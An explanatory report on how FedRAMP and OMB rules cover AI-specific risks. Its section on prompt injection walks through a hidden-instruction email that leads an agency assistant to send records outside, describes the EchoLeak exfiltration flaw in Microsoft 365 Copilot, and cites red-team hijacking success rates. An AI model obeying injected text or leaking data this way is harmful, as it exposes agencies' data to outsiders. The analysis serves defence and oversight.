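# Whether FedRAMP security controls address AI-specific risks

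## What FedRAMP checks when it certifies an AI service

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets the security of commercial cloud services that US federal agencies want to use. The government created it in 2011 so that agencies could share one security assessment of a product instead of each doing its own. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the program and publishes the results in an online catalog, the FedRAMP Marketplace. The catalog now includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

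FedRAMP takes its requirements from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalog of security and privacy safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST did not write the catalog with language models in mind, and they pose risks that a database does not. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads it may follow them. A model can also reveal data from its training or from other users' files, and people can use it to cause harm. How far FedRAMP's requirements cover these risks depends first on what the program tests.

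### Who does what

The cloud service provider builds the service and documents its security. An independent assessment firm recognized by FedRAMP examines the service against FedRAMP's requirements. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify the service. Each agency then decides for itself whether to accept the remaining risk and use the service, and records its approval in an authorization to operate (ATO).

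FedRAMP used to call its own finding an "authorization" too. It adopted the word "certification" to avoid confusion with the ATO, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The two decisions remain separate. When OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT had passed at the middle level, it noted that use was still subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions.

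Under FedRAMP's June rules (2026), a provider first obtains a Marketplace listing. It then submits a package of evidence that it has checked within the previous seven days. All but the entry-level certification also require an independent assessment no more than three months old. The provider is responsible for the package's accuracy even if a consultant wrote it. On the "agency" path, a sponsoring agency must already have signed an ATO. On the "program" path, FedRAMP certifies the service without a sponsor. According to FedRAMP's May preview of its rules on *Agency Use* (2026), agencies that later consider the service must base their own decisions on the existing package.

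FedRAMP can certify a service even when its reviewers are not satisfied. Dudley and Burke (2026) reported in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* that FedRAMP authorized a large Microsoft cloud product even though FedRAMP's reviewers could not vouch for its security. Microsoft had for years failed to explain fully how it protects sensitive information as it moves between servers.

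### Controls and baselines

Each control in SP 800-53 has a code, a title and a short instruction, often with a blank for the organization to fill in. For example, SI-10, Information Input Validation, belongs to the system and information integrity family. It requires an organization to check the validity of the system inputs it lists in the blank. Many controls have enhancements, which are marked by a second number in brackets. AC-06 limits users to the access their work requires, and AC-06 (09) adds a log of what privileged users do.

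A baseline is the set of controls that a service needs at a given level of potential harm. FedRAMP has one for each of its Certification Classes B, C and D, which replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels in May 2026. Each class requires many more controls than the one below it. SI-10 and AC-06 are first required at Class C.

Until this year, FedRAMP set most of the values left blank in the controls. *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that FedRAMP would withdraw the vast majority of these values and nearly all of its guidance on individual controls. FedRAMP argued that providers were committing only to the fixed minimum. If it required an action every 30 days, they committed to 30 days even when their commercial product did it daily. Providers now set their own values and list them in a Security Decision Record, which FedRAMP and agencies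 can review. An agency has to read that record to find out what a control means for a particular chatbot.

### From control narratives to security indicators

FedRAMP offers two types of certification. In the older type, Rev5, named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, the provider documents how it meets each control. In the newer type, 20x, which dates from March 2025, the provider demonstrates security outcomes, largely with automated evidence. FedRAMP states these outcomes as Key Security Indicators (KSIs). FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) explains the idea by drawing on NIST's advice that organizations need a way to describe key capabilities as the number of controls grows.

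The current list, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), has 46 entries, none of which refers to artificial intelligence. Entries cover encryption, account privileges, staff training, backups and suppliers, among other topics. The entry on logging changes reads, in full, "Modifications to the cloud service offering are logged and monitored." FedRAMP maps that sentence to nine SP 800-53 controls and enhancements.

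The demands rise with the class under both types:

| Class | Former level | Rev5: controls, including enhancements | 20x: automated checks per KSI | 20x: record of past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (new entry level) | No separate list | Optional | Optional |
| B | Low | 155 | At least one, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Moderate | 322 | At least two, mandatory | Six months, mandatory |
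| D | High | 409 | At least four, mandatory | Eighteen months, mandatory |

A new service that lacks the required history can still be certified if it can collect the data and agrees to do so. Class A requires much less: the provider reuses a recent outside review, such as a SOC 2 Type II report (a common commercial security audit), and addresses only seven KSIs. A new independent assessment is optional. FedRAMP (2026) gives a Class A service 12 months from its first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class.

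Automated checks work for facts that a script can read from a system's settings, such as whether stored files are encrypted or who holds an administrator account. Settings don't show how a model will respond to a hostile document, so a provider would have to test that separately, and no KSI requires such a test.

The rules for both types are now in one document, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released on June 24. They have applied to new 20x certifications since July 4 and become mandatory for Rev5 on January 1, 2027, with some grace periods. FedRAMP will stop accepting requests for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. *Time for a Change* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives December 31, 2028 as the date when existing Rev5 certifications are due to end. In its June notice, FedRAMP said only that they would probably end no later than 2029. The KSIs will therefore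 soon matter more than the Rev5 control lists for an AI company entering the federal market.

### The scope of the test

In January 2024, FedRAMP released a draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) in response to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which directed the government to speed up its access to generative AI. According to the draft, FedRAMP's process considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data that a provider protects. This means that outsiders should not be able to read the data, nobody should be able to alter it improperly, and the agency should be able to reach it when needed. The process "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality" of a service. FedRAMP left that judgment to agencies and advised them to consult their Chief AI Officers about generative AI.

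The document was a draft, but FedRAMP described this limit as true of all its authorizations. IoT World Today reported in *Federal framework prioritizes emerging tech for government use* that the final version kept it. The 2026 rules on incidents are similarly limited. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes the new definition of a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Providers report losses of availability through a separate process.

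A chatbot that invents a court ruling, or gives worse answers to some groups than to others, can hold a valid FedRAMP certification, because neither fault exposes an agency's data, corrupts it or cuts off access to it. A prompt injection that makes the chatbot send an agency's files to a stranger does fall within FedRAMP's stated scope because it breaches confidentiality, whether or not any control would stop it.

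Models also change after certification. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Consolidated Rules' three categories of significant change. A provider doesn't have to give notice of a "routine recurring" change. It must notify FedRAMP and its agency customers within 10 business days of finishing an "adaptive" change, and must give 30 business days' warning before a "transformative" one. The provider decides which category applies, so a company that replaces the model behind its chatbot would make the first judgment about how much risk the new model brings.

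### What FedRAMP has asked of AI services

FedRAMP has twice written criteria specifically for AI products. Both times it was deciding whose application to review first.

The January 2024 draft covered chat interfaces, tools for writing and debugging code, and image generators. FedRAMP proposed to place as many as three services of each kind near the front of the review queue. To qualify, a provider would report a score on a public benchmark, and FedRAMP planned to require a score in the top quarter of that benchmark's leaderboard. The choices for chatbots included MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and HellaSwag, which asks a model to complete sentences. These benchmarks measure ability, not whether a model resists manipulation or keeps data private. FedRAMP wrote that the scores would establish eligibility for priority and would not assess a product's overall quality. A prioritized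 service would wait less time for its review, but the review would take about as long as any other.

FedRAMP received more than 200 comments and dropped the benchmarks from the final framework of June 2024. It conceded that they would quickly become outdated, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *FedRAMP finalizes emerging technology prioritization framework*. Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes 'fast pass' approval process for AI tools* reported that commenters had also asked how the benchmarks related to agencies' different uses. In place of the benchmarks, providers submitted links to model cards, public documents in which developers describe a model's intended uses, training data and limitations. Submitting a link does not oblige the provider to reduce any risks the card discloses.

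FedRAMP prioritized eligible services by customer demand. Under the *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024), a provider earned one point for each current federal customer, half a point for each indirect customer and a quarter point for each potential customer. It needed three points and at least one current customer. The final framework added one condition that directly concerned models. A prioritized service could use government data for general AI training only if the agency opted in, according to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024).

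The framework lasted about seven months. FedRAMP (2026) records in its changelog that it took the page down on January 28, 2025, under President Trump's order rescinding earlier executive actions.

Priority for AI returned that summer. On August 12, 2025, the Chief Information Officers Council, which brings together the agencies' technology heads, urged FedRAMP to put conversational AI for everyday use by federal workers first. GSA (2025) presented the resulting initiative as a way to speed up adoption, and acknowledged that it would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects. The criteria that FedRAMP (2025) published on August 18 required a service to:

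- offer business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and usage analytics;
- guarantee data separation, so that any model information from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer authorizes its release;
- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have the council's recommendation;
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
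- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

Only the condition on data separation addresses a risk specific to AI models. It covers one way data can leak, through training, but not prompt injection or misuse. In its entry for ChatGPT, the first service on the priority list, FedRAMP writes that the product "guarantees data separation and protection" but does not describe a test of the guarantee. Role-based access is also useful, but any business software might need it.

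Prioritized AI providers had to meet the same submission requirements as other companies in the first 20x pilot, but they could submit outside the normal window and received extra support from FedRAMP before and after the decision. FedRAMP thus gave them a faster route to the general security test but did not add a test of the model's behavior.

### Certified AI services in late 2026

In December 2025, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) forecast that the first three prioritized AI services would complete 20x at the Low level in January 2026. The FedRAMP listing for ChatGPT gives January 9 as its certification date. The product reached Moderate, now Class C, in April. By early November the main AI companies stood as follows, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*:

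| Company or service | Position under 20x |
|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full certification, Class C |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Pilot certification, Class C |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | Pilot certification, Class B |
| Anthropic | Certification process begun |

Pilot certifications predate the Consolidated Rules, and the Marketplace has labeled them as such since October 21. Perplexity, whose product combines a language model with live web search, was the first company to earn Class C under the new rules. FedRAMP's changelog lists no second full Class C certification through November 16. At the time of Will's report, seven services held Class A, and no service held a full Class B or any Class D certification under 20x. FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it formally in early 2027.

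Few agency approvals appear in the public record. Perplexity's listing showed three (EconoTimes, *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified*, 2026), and ChatGPT's showed one in August. These figures may understate use. FedRAMP has said agencies already use pilot products widely, but that it lacks the data to show this in the Marketplace.

A certification also covers a specific version of a product. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists fewer features for government customers than for commercial ones, and in mid-2026 the government web version supported only the ordinary chat mode. OpenAI plans to add the missing features through FedRAMP's procedure for significant changes, so agencies may later face risks from features the service lacked when FedRAMP first certified it.

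## How the controls apply to prompt injection, data leakage and misuse

People who say that FedRAMP has a "gap" on AI can mean any of three things, and each needs a different remedy:

- NIST's catalog has no control that fits the risk, so NIST would have to write one.
- The catalog has a suitable control, but FedRAMP's baselines leave it out, so FedRAMP would have to add it.
- A baseline includes a suitable control, but the assessor checks it without any test aimed at AI. The wording can stay as it is, and the assessment has to change.

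Output filtering is in the catalog but not in the baselines. Under SI-15, an organization checks that a program's output is "consistent with the expected content". A chatbot provider could use it to look for customer records or suspicious links in a reply before the user sees it. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* page assigns no class to SI-15 or to SI-10 (06), whose full text is "Prevent untrusted data injections." A provider can therefore earn even a Class D certification without implementing either control.

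Adding SI-10 (06) would help less than its wording suggests. In its notes on the enhancement, NIST recommends interfaces that keep data separate from code. This separation works against older attacks, in which someone types a database command into a form field. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its instructions and the document it is processing as one stream of text.

### An email with hidden instructions

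Suppose an agency's AI assistant can read an employee's email, search the agency's records and send messages. An outsider sends the employee an email with hidden text telling the assistant to find certain records and send them to an outside address. When the employee later asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the hidden text along with the rest.

| Control | Rev5 classes | Likely effect on the attack |
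|---|---|---|
| SI-10, input validation | C, D | Stops some attempts, if the provider checks email text |
| AC-06, least privilege | C, D | Limits which records the assistant can reach |
| AC-04, information flow | C, D | Stops the transfer, if the provider's policy covers it |
| SC-07, boundary protection | B, C, D | Stops transfers to unapproved destinations |
| AU family, logging | B, C, D | Records the transfer |
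| CA-08, penetration testing | B, C, D | Reveals the weakness in advance, if testers look for it |

FedRAMP does not specify which inputs SI-10 covers, so a provider could list login forms and file uploads and omit the emails that the assistant reads. A provider that includes emails still has to decide what makes one valid. Software can check the format of a date, but an email can contain any text, and the hidden instructions are ordinary sentences. Providers can filter for text that resembles an attack, which will catch some attempts and miss others.

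AC-06 limits the damage if the assistant obeys the email, but doesn't prevent it from obeying. According to FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* page, the control applies to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits the assistant well. If the assistant can open only this employee's files, the attacker can get only those. If it can't send mail outside the agency, the attack fails. However, AC-06 permits whatever access the assigned task requires, which is very broad if an agency wants an assistant to answer questions about all its records.

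AC-04 could do more because it requires the provider to enforce a policy on where information may flow within the system and between connected systems. A policy that barred the assistant from sending records out once it had read text from an outsider would stop the attack even if the model followed the hidden instructions. But the provider writes the policy. FedRAMP also leaves two enhancements that would suit an AI assistant out of every baseline: human review of chosen information flows, AC-04 (09), and a check for prohibited information in transfers between security domains, AC-04 (15).

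SC-07 covers the system's outer boundary. At Class C and above, the provider must also block network traffic by default and allow only listed exceptions, according to FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* page. This would stop the assistant from contacting an unknown server, but it would not stop records from leaving by a permitted route, such as the agency's own email system. Only Class D adds SC-07 (10), which requires the provider to prevent data from being smuggled out and to test that protection.

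An attack can get past both an input filter and a list of trusted destinations. One example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot can search a user's email and files, and an outsider's email could lead it to place internal data in a web address, which the user's browser then opened without the user clicking anything. The email passed Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, and the data left through a Microsoft address that the application already trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

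Logging would show investigators that the assistant had sent the message. For AU-12, FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires the provider, at a minimum, to generate audit records on all system and network components that can produce them, but the organization chooses which types of event to log. Unless the provider also keeps the prompt and the documents that the assistant read, the log may look as if the employee asked for the message. Staff who review the logs under AU-06 may notice the transfer, but by then the assistant has already sent the records.

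Penetration testing (CA-08), in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, could show whether the other controls work. FedRAMP is stricter than NIST, which requires this testing only in its High baseline. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* page lists penetration testing starting at Class B, and adds independent testers and red-team exercises, which simulate a real adversary, starting at Class C. Class D also requires specialized assessments, which a provider may choose from a list of eight options that includes "malicious user testing" and a data leakage assessment.

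The provider decides which components to test and which exercises to run. FedRAMP's remaining guidance on controls doesn't mention AI. For CA-08, it refers providers to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which requires them to find vulnerabilities with "appropriate techniques" and gives penetration testing and bug bounties as examples. That rule becomes mandatory on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 2027. FedRAMP's older *Penetration Test Guidance* requires testers to follow general NIST guides, including SP 800-115 from 2008. A tester who attacked the network and the login page but never sent the assistant a hostile email could still satisfy the wording of CA-08.

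The choice of test can greatly change the result. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), NIST described attacks on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The strongest existing attack in a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest attack that red-teamers developed for the exercise. Trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is now old and these rates don't describe current products, but they show that a provider could truthfully report a low rate from an off-the-shelf test and still have a vulnerable assistant.

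### The Key Security Indicators

The result for the email attack is similar under 20x. No KSI mentions AI models, prompts or training data. The words "model" and "training" appear in FedRAMP's list, but they refer to authorization models and staff training.

FedRAMP maps SI-10 to three indicators about minimizing the attack surface, restricting network traffic and reviewing the security of software development. A provider could demonstrate all three without examining the text its assistant reads. Least privilege fits AI better because one indicator requires tightly limited access for "all user and non-user accounts and services", which includes an assistant with its own account.

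Neither SI-15 nor CA-08 maps to any indicator, but 20x providers must still look for weaknesses. FedRAMP moved vulnerability detection from the KSI list to a separate rule this year, and in October it mapped penetration testing and red-team exercises to that rule. Under this rule too, the provider chooses its techniques.

### MITRE's guide for assessors

In *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, reviews how the catalog applies to AI systems. The paper divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (infrastructure and networks), the platform (the application and AI software), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. For each threat, it lists the controls that apply to each element and describes the residual risk, which is what remains after an organization has applied them.

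They mark 100 controls and enhancements as affected by AI and recommend including all of them in the security plans of AI systems. According to their table, 85 are already in at least one of NIST's own baselines. The other 15 include the AC-04 enhancements on human review and prohibited information. SI-15 (information output filtering) is not among the 100, although they warn in the same document that AI responses may contain poorly filtered sensitive data and advise developers to restrict what the AI returns.

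SAFE-AI has one entry for indirect prompt injection, where the instructions arrive in a document or web page, and another for direct injection, where the attacker types them into the chat. Both entries list malicious code protection, system monitoring and input validation. The indirect entry also lists least privilege, log review and limits on who can change the system, while the direct entry adds access enforcement. Neither entry lists a control for the model itself. Neither includes AC-04 or SC-07, so an assessor who worked only from these entries could overlook the controls that might stop records from leaving the system. AC-04 appears in a separate entry on the disclosure of sensitive information.

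Kressel and colleagues don't expect the listed controls to solve prompt injection. They write that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be" because injected text can come from any uncontrolled source. They add that harmless-looking text may exploit an unknown flaw in how the model responds.

The guide also supplies interview questions for assessors. Under SI-10, the assessor asks what checks the system runs on a prompt before it runs a query or takes an action, and how the provider updates its filters so that attackers can't bypass them. Under AC-06, the questions cover each plugin's permissions and the limits on the model's autonomy. Under SI-04, on system monitoring, the assessor asks how the system detects indirect injection.

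These questions are far more specific than anything in FedRAMP's guidance, but the expected answers are mostly sentences with a blank for the provider's method. They don't set a success rate that a filter has to meet. For CA-08, the assessor asks only how often the provider runs penetration tests and what the tests cover. A provider could answer every question and still leave the assessor unsure whether the hidden email would work.

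The agency would have to supply some of the answers. Kressel and colleagues note that controls on AI services are usually "hybrid", meaning that the provider carries out part of a control and the organization using the service does the rest. In the email example, the provider builds the permission settings, but the agency may decide which mailboxes and records to connect.

### Data leakage

An AI service can leak data without any attack. The controls cover keeping customers' data separate fairly well, retention only partly, and training on agency data hardly at all.

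SC-04 requires a provider to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". Customers of an AI service may share servers, stored prompts or a search index, and an assessor can test whether one customer's text appears in replies to another. AC-04 (21) adds the separation of information flows. Under Rev5, FedRAMP requires both controls only at Class C and above. Data can also leak between colleagues, for example when an assistant quotes a personnel file to someone who couldn't have opened it. Under AC-03, which applies at Class B and above, the assistant has to follow the permissions of the person asking.

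SI-12, which applies from Class B upward, covers retention. It requires providers to manage and retain information in line with laws and policies, but sets no period for keeping prompts or replies. No Rev5 baseline includes SI-12 (03), an enhancement on disposal. The 20x rules go further, with an indicator on quickly removing unwanted customer data when an agency requests it, including from backups if appropriate. That indicator has both an optional and a required form.

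Information is harder to delete from a model that has learned it than from a chat log. Kressel and colleagues distinguish between models that change when they process sensitive information and models that don't. A locally run model that doesn't change can't leak the information as a result of processing it, though logs and stored prompts still can. If the model does change, for instance because the provider trains it on the information, the organization must assume that the model now contains it. Someone may be able to extract it with the right prompts, so the organization must protect the model itself as sensitive information.

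The MITRE team cites the Bell-LaPadula model, a classic computer security rule that sensitive information should not flow to a less secure environment. Under this rule, a developer who tuned a model on an agency's case files could not copy the model to an ordinary test server, and serving it to other customers would be a disclosure. Mistakes would also be difficult to clean up, because IR-09, the control on information spills, requires an organization to eradicate the spilled information from the contaminated component. For a trained model, that could mean reverting to an earlier version or retraining.

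These controls address the results of training on agency data, but none covers whether a provider may train on it. The closest, SI-12 (02), applies only to personal information and isn't in any FedRAMP baseline. In 2025, FedRAMP required prioritized AI services to guarantee data separation as a condition for faster review, but it didn't add this requirement to the baselines. For other services, an agency has to specify in its contract whether the provider may train on its data.

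### Misuse and harmful output

Misuse by people with valid accounts is an old security problem, and the catalog has controls for it. Suppose an employee of a benefits office asks the assistant to collect everything the agency holds on a neighbor. Least privilege helps only if the employee lacks access to the files. AC-02 (12) requires providers to monitor accounts for atypical use and report it. FedRAMP includes this control from Class C, whereas NIST reserves it for the High baseline. The provider defines what counts as atypical, though, and a monitor that counts queries could miss abuse through an assistant, because a single prompt may now do a search that once took dozens of queries. SAFE-AI states, under residual risk for insider threats, that the controls make such activity harder to carry out and easier to spot but can't eliminate it.

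A user may also try to persuade an AI assistant to ignore its safety restrictions. This becomes a security matter if the assistant then runs a command or opens a file that the user isn't authorized to use, which breaches access rules, so AC-03 and AC-06 apply. If it instead writes instructions for making a weapon, the harm is outside FedRAMP's stated scope, because no federal data has leaked, changed or become unavailable.

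The catalog has no suitable control for output of this kind. SI-15 comes closest, but a provider can't specify the expected content of a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. Kressel and colleagues reproduce NIST's list of 12 AI risks, which includes false statements, hateful content and help with chemical or biological weapons, but they place fairness, explainability and reliability outside their scope as not directly related to security. That boundary is reasonable for a security guide, and NIST covers these risks in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, but a FedRAMP certification gives an agency no evidence about them.

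### Whether general controls are enough

One argument for leaving the controls as they are is that their blanks let a provider adapt them to technology that NIST had not foreseen. The provider can list retrieved documents as inputs under SI-10, or choose prompt injection as its red-team exercise under CA-08 (02). SAFE-AI supports this argument because it relies entirely on existing controls, and Kressel and colleagues expect the assessment process to "remain largely the same". In the email example, too, the most dependable defenses were ordinary limits on what the assistant could open and where it could send things, because they work even when hostile text misleads the model. A new control that required the model to recognize hostile text would be less dependable, because the model could miss some of it.

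But providers don't have to fill in the blanks this way, and an assessor may not notice when one hasn't. Kressel and colleagues warn that assessors used to traditional systems "may fail to address important AI-specific threats and vulnerabilities". FedRAMP's record with conventional technology is not reassuring either, as the Microsoft case that Dudley and Burke reported for ProPublica shows. Engineers can at least diagram how a cloud service protects data between servers, whereas SAFE-AI describes models as "essentially opaque".

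The reply is the stronger argument on prompt injection. The baselines from Class C upward contain controls that could stop or contain the email attack, but FedRAMP doesn't require evidence that anyone has tried the attack. A provider could supply that evidence without changing the catalog, by naming email text as an input under SI-10 and reporting how often hostile emails succeeded in a red-team exercise.

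## What the White House AI memos leave to agencies

FedRAMP does not require a provider to show how its AI assistant responds to a hostile email, so an agency that wants to know has to find out another way. The agency's own duties come mainly from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal management policy. OMB has issued two memos on agencies' use of AI, and the second replaced the first. Neither mentions FedRAMP, although both refer to the authorization to operate (ATO).

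### M-24-10: AI that affects rights or safety

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, March 2024) set up two categories of AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB also listed uses it presumed to fall into each category, such as controlling electrical grids and deciding who is eligible for benefits.

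Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to apply minimum practices to safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI, or stop using it. Before using a system, an agency had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it, review the risks at least once a year, train the operators and keep people in charge of significant decisions. Agencies had further duties for rights-impacting AI, such as checking for discrimination, telling people about adverse decisions and offering a human alternative where practicable.

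OMB required agencies to enforce these practices through existing mechanisms where possible, such as the Authorization to Operate (ATO) process for security approval. Chief AI Officers were to help colleagues in "evaluating Authorizations to Operate based on risks from the use of AI". OMB also wrote that agencies "should monitor and defend the AI from AI-specific exploits", and pointed them to MITRE and NIST catalogs of such attacks. For generative AI, it encouraged agencies to require red-team results in contracts, though its examples were misleading or unsafe outputs rather than prompt injection.

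### M-25-21: a single high-impact category

In April 2025, the Trump administration rescinded M-24-10 and issued OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It has one category, "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. Agencies must:

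- test the AI before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer in the agency examines and the official accepting the risk signs;
- monitor performance and adverse effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
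- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to adopt the practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. A Chief AI Officer can waive a practice for a specific application after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it each year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, but they must still follow the practices where practicable.

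M-25-21 says less about attacks than its predecessor. OMB dropped the sentence on AI-specific exploits and the advice on red-team results. Agencies must still test, where feasible, for adverse effects on "the performance and security of AI functionality". This requirement could cover prompt injection but does not name it.

OMB also separated AI risk from system security more firmly, writing that the process for accepting AI risk "is separate from, and does not supersede, the authorization process for information systems". One official may therefore accept the risk of using the AI while another signs the ATO. Prompt injection can concern both. OMB lists the manipulation of AI among the sources of risk that the memo covers, but excludes risks to the confidentiality of the data that a model takes in. One interpretation is that the AI review covers hidden text that changes a model's recommendation,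 while the ATO covers hidden text that makes the model reveal a file. Each official could then assume that the other had ordered testing for prompt injection.

### Whether to test centrally

Some people in government wanted a central process from the start. At a conference in July 2024, Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, said he saw "a desire to have almost like a FedRAMP-like process" for the risks specific to generative AI, according to MeriTalk. He thought OMB had instead left those risks to individual agencies in M-24-10 because the government has no central mechanism for managing all operational risks. He warned against treating them as an IT problem that "some model evaluation" could settle centrally. OMB has since replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which also leaves these risks to agencies.

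Boyce's argument is strongest where the risk depends on how an agency uses the product. An invented fact does little harm in a draft meeting agenda but much more in a disability decision. FedRAMP took a similar position in 2024, when it left judgments about a product's functionality to agencies. The damage from the hostile email in the earlier example also depended on which records the agency had connected to its assistant.

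The first argument for central testing is that it would avoid duplicated work. By December 2025, 43 agencies had signed up for GSA's low-cost contracts with the major AI companies, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). If each agency tested the same few models with the same adversarial prompts, most of the work would be repeated. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2024) (M-24-15) justifies FedRAMP itself on the same grounds. M-25-21 directs agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance but does not create a common test.

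Agencies also often lack access to the model. Many buy AI through a reseller or as part of another product, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) acknowledges that what they can learn then depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. FedRAMP is in a better position to get this information because providers already submit evidence to it. M-24-15 also provides for expert red-team assessments during or after certification, and FedRAMP could arguably use these to test for prompt injection without a new law.

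Boyce doubted that a central evaluation would be sufficient, but it could still cover part of the testing. FedRAMP could measure how often a product in its standard configuration follows instructions in hostile text, and each agency could then test the product with its own data and permissions.

### Contract rules since April 2025

OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, as a companion to M-25-21 on the same day. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to later renewals. It excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. For other AI, contracts must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must provide the access and time to do so. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then require results detailed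 enough for others to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

M-25-22 also requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public inputs and outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The SP 800-53 controls barely address the risk of such training.

In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04, the memo on "unbiased AI principles" cited above. It implements an executive order requiring that language models the government buys be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies seeking to buy a model must now request an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; resources for users; and a way to report biased or untruthful output. They may ask for more, including the results of red-teaming for bias, but OMB advised them to focus on matters "directly relevant to the Principles". The memo expires after two years unless OMB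 extends it.

GSA has written its own contract clause. According to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), the first draft, from March, would have let the government run automated assessments of an AI system at any time. After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft in June, on safeguarding data in language models. According to PubKGroup, that draft prohibited training on government data, required notice of incidents within 72 hours and extended the relevant duties to subcontractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the draft also exempted trade secrets from the duty to supply documentation. A provider could try to use such an exemption to withhold details of its filters.

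GSA issued the clause around October 1 as a "deviation", which lets it use the language before formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause includes some changes that industry groups had requested. It took effect on October 19, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

Published evidence of compliance with all these rules consists largely of plans and instructions, such as the Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) and a letter that the Department of Energy (2026) issued in May to carry out M-26-04. These documents describe what an agency intends to do, but don't show whether it has tested a particular tool. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not their test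 results.

### The presumption of adequacy

The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 constrains agencies that want more security evidence than FedRAMP collects. Under the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies*, the security assessment in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate". Agencies remain responsible for their own information security, and an agency head can still find "a demonstrable need for additional security requirements". The provision expires in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

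Under M-24-15, an agency can overcome the presumption by showing a demonstrable need or by finding the package "wholly or substantially deficient". OMB gives the example of an agency that must add controls to meet specific legal requirements for its use of the system. OMB also wrote that FedRAMP does not replace other OMB requirements in areas such as privacy and cybersecurity.

FedRAMP turned the presumption into a rule for agencies, AGU-AGC-NAR, which took effect on July 4, 2026 with no grace period. Agencies must not "require additional information or materials" from certified services beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency head or an authorized delegate determines there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. The rule does not cover requests for clarification or general questions about the certification data (FedRAMP (2026)).

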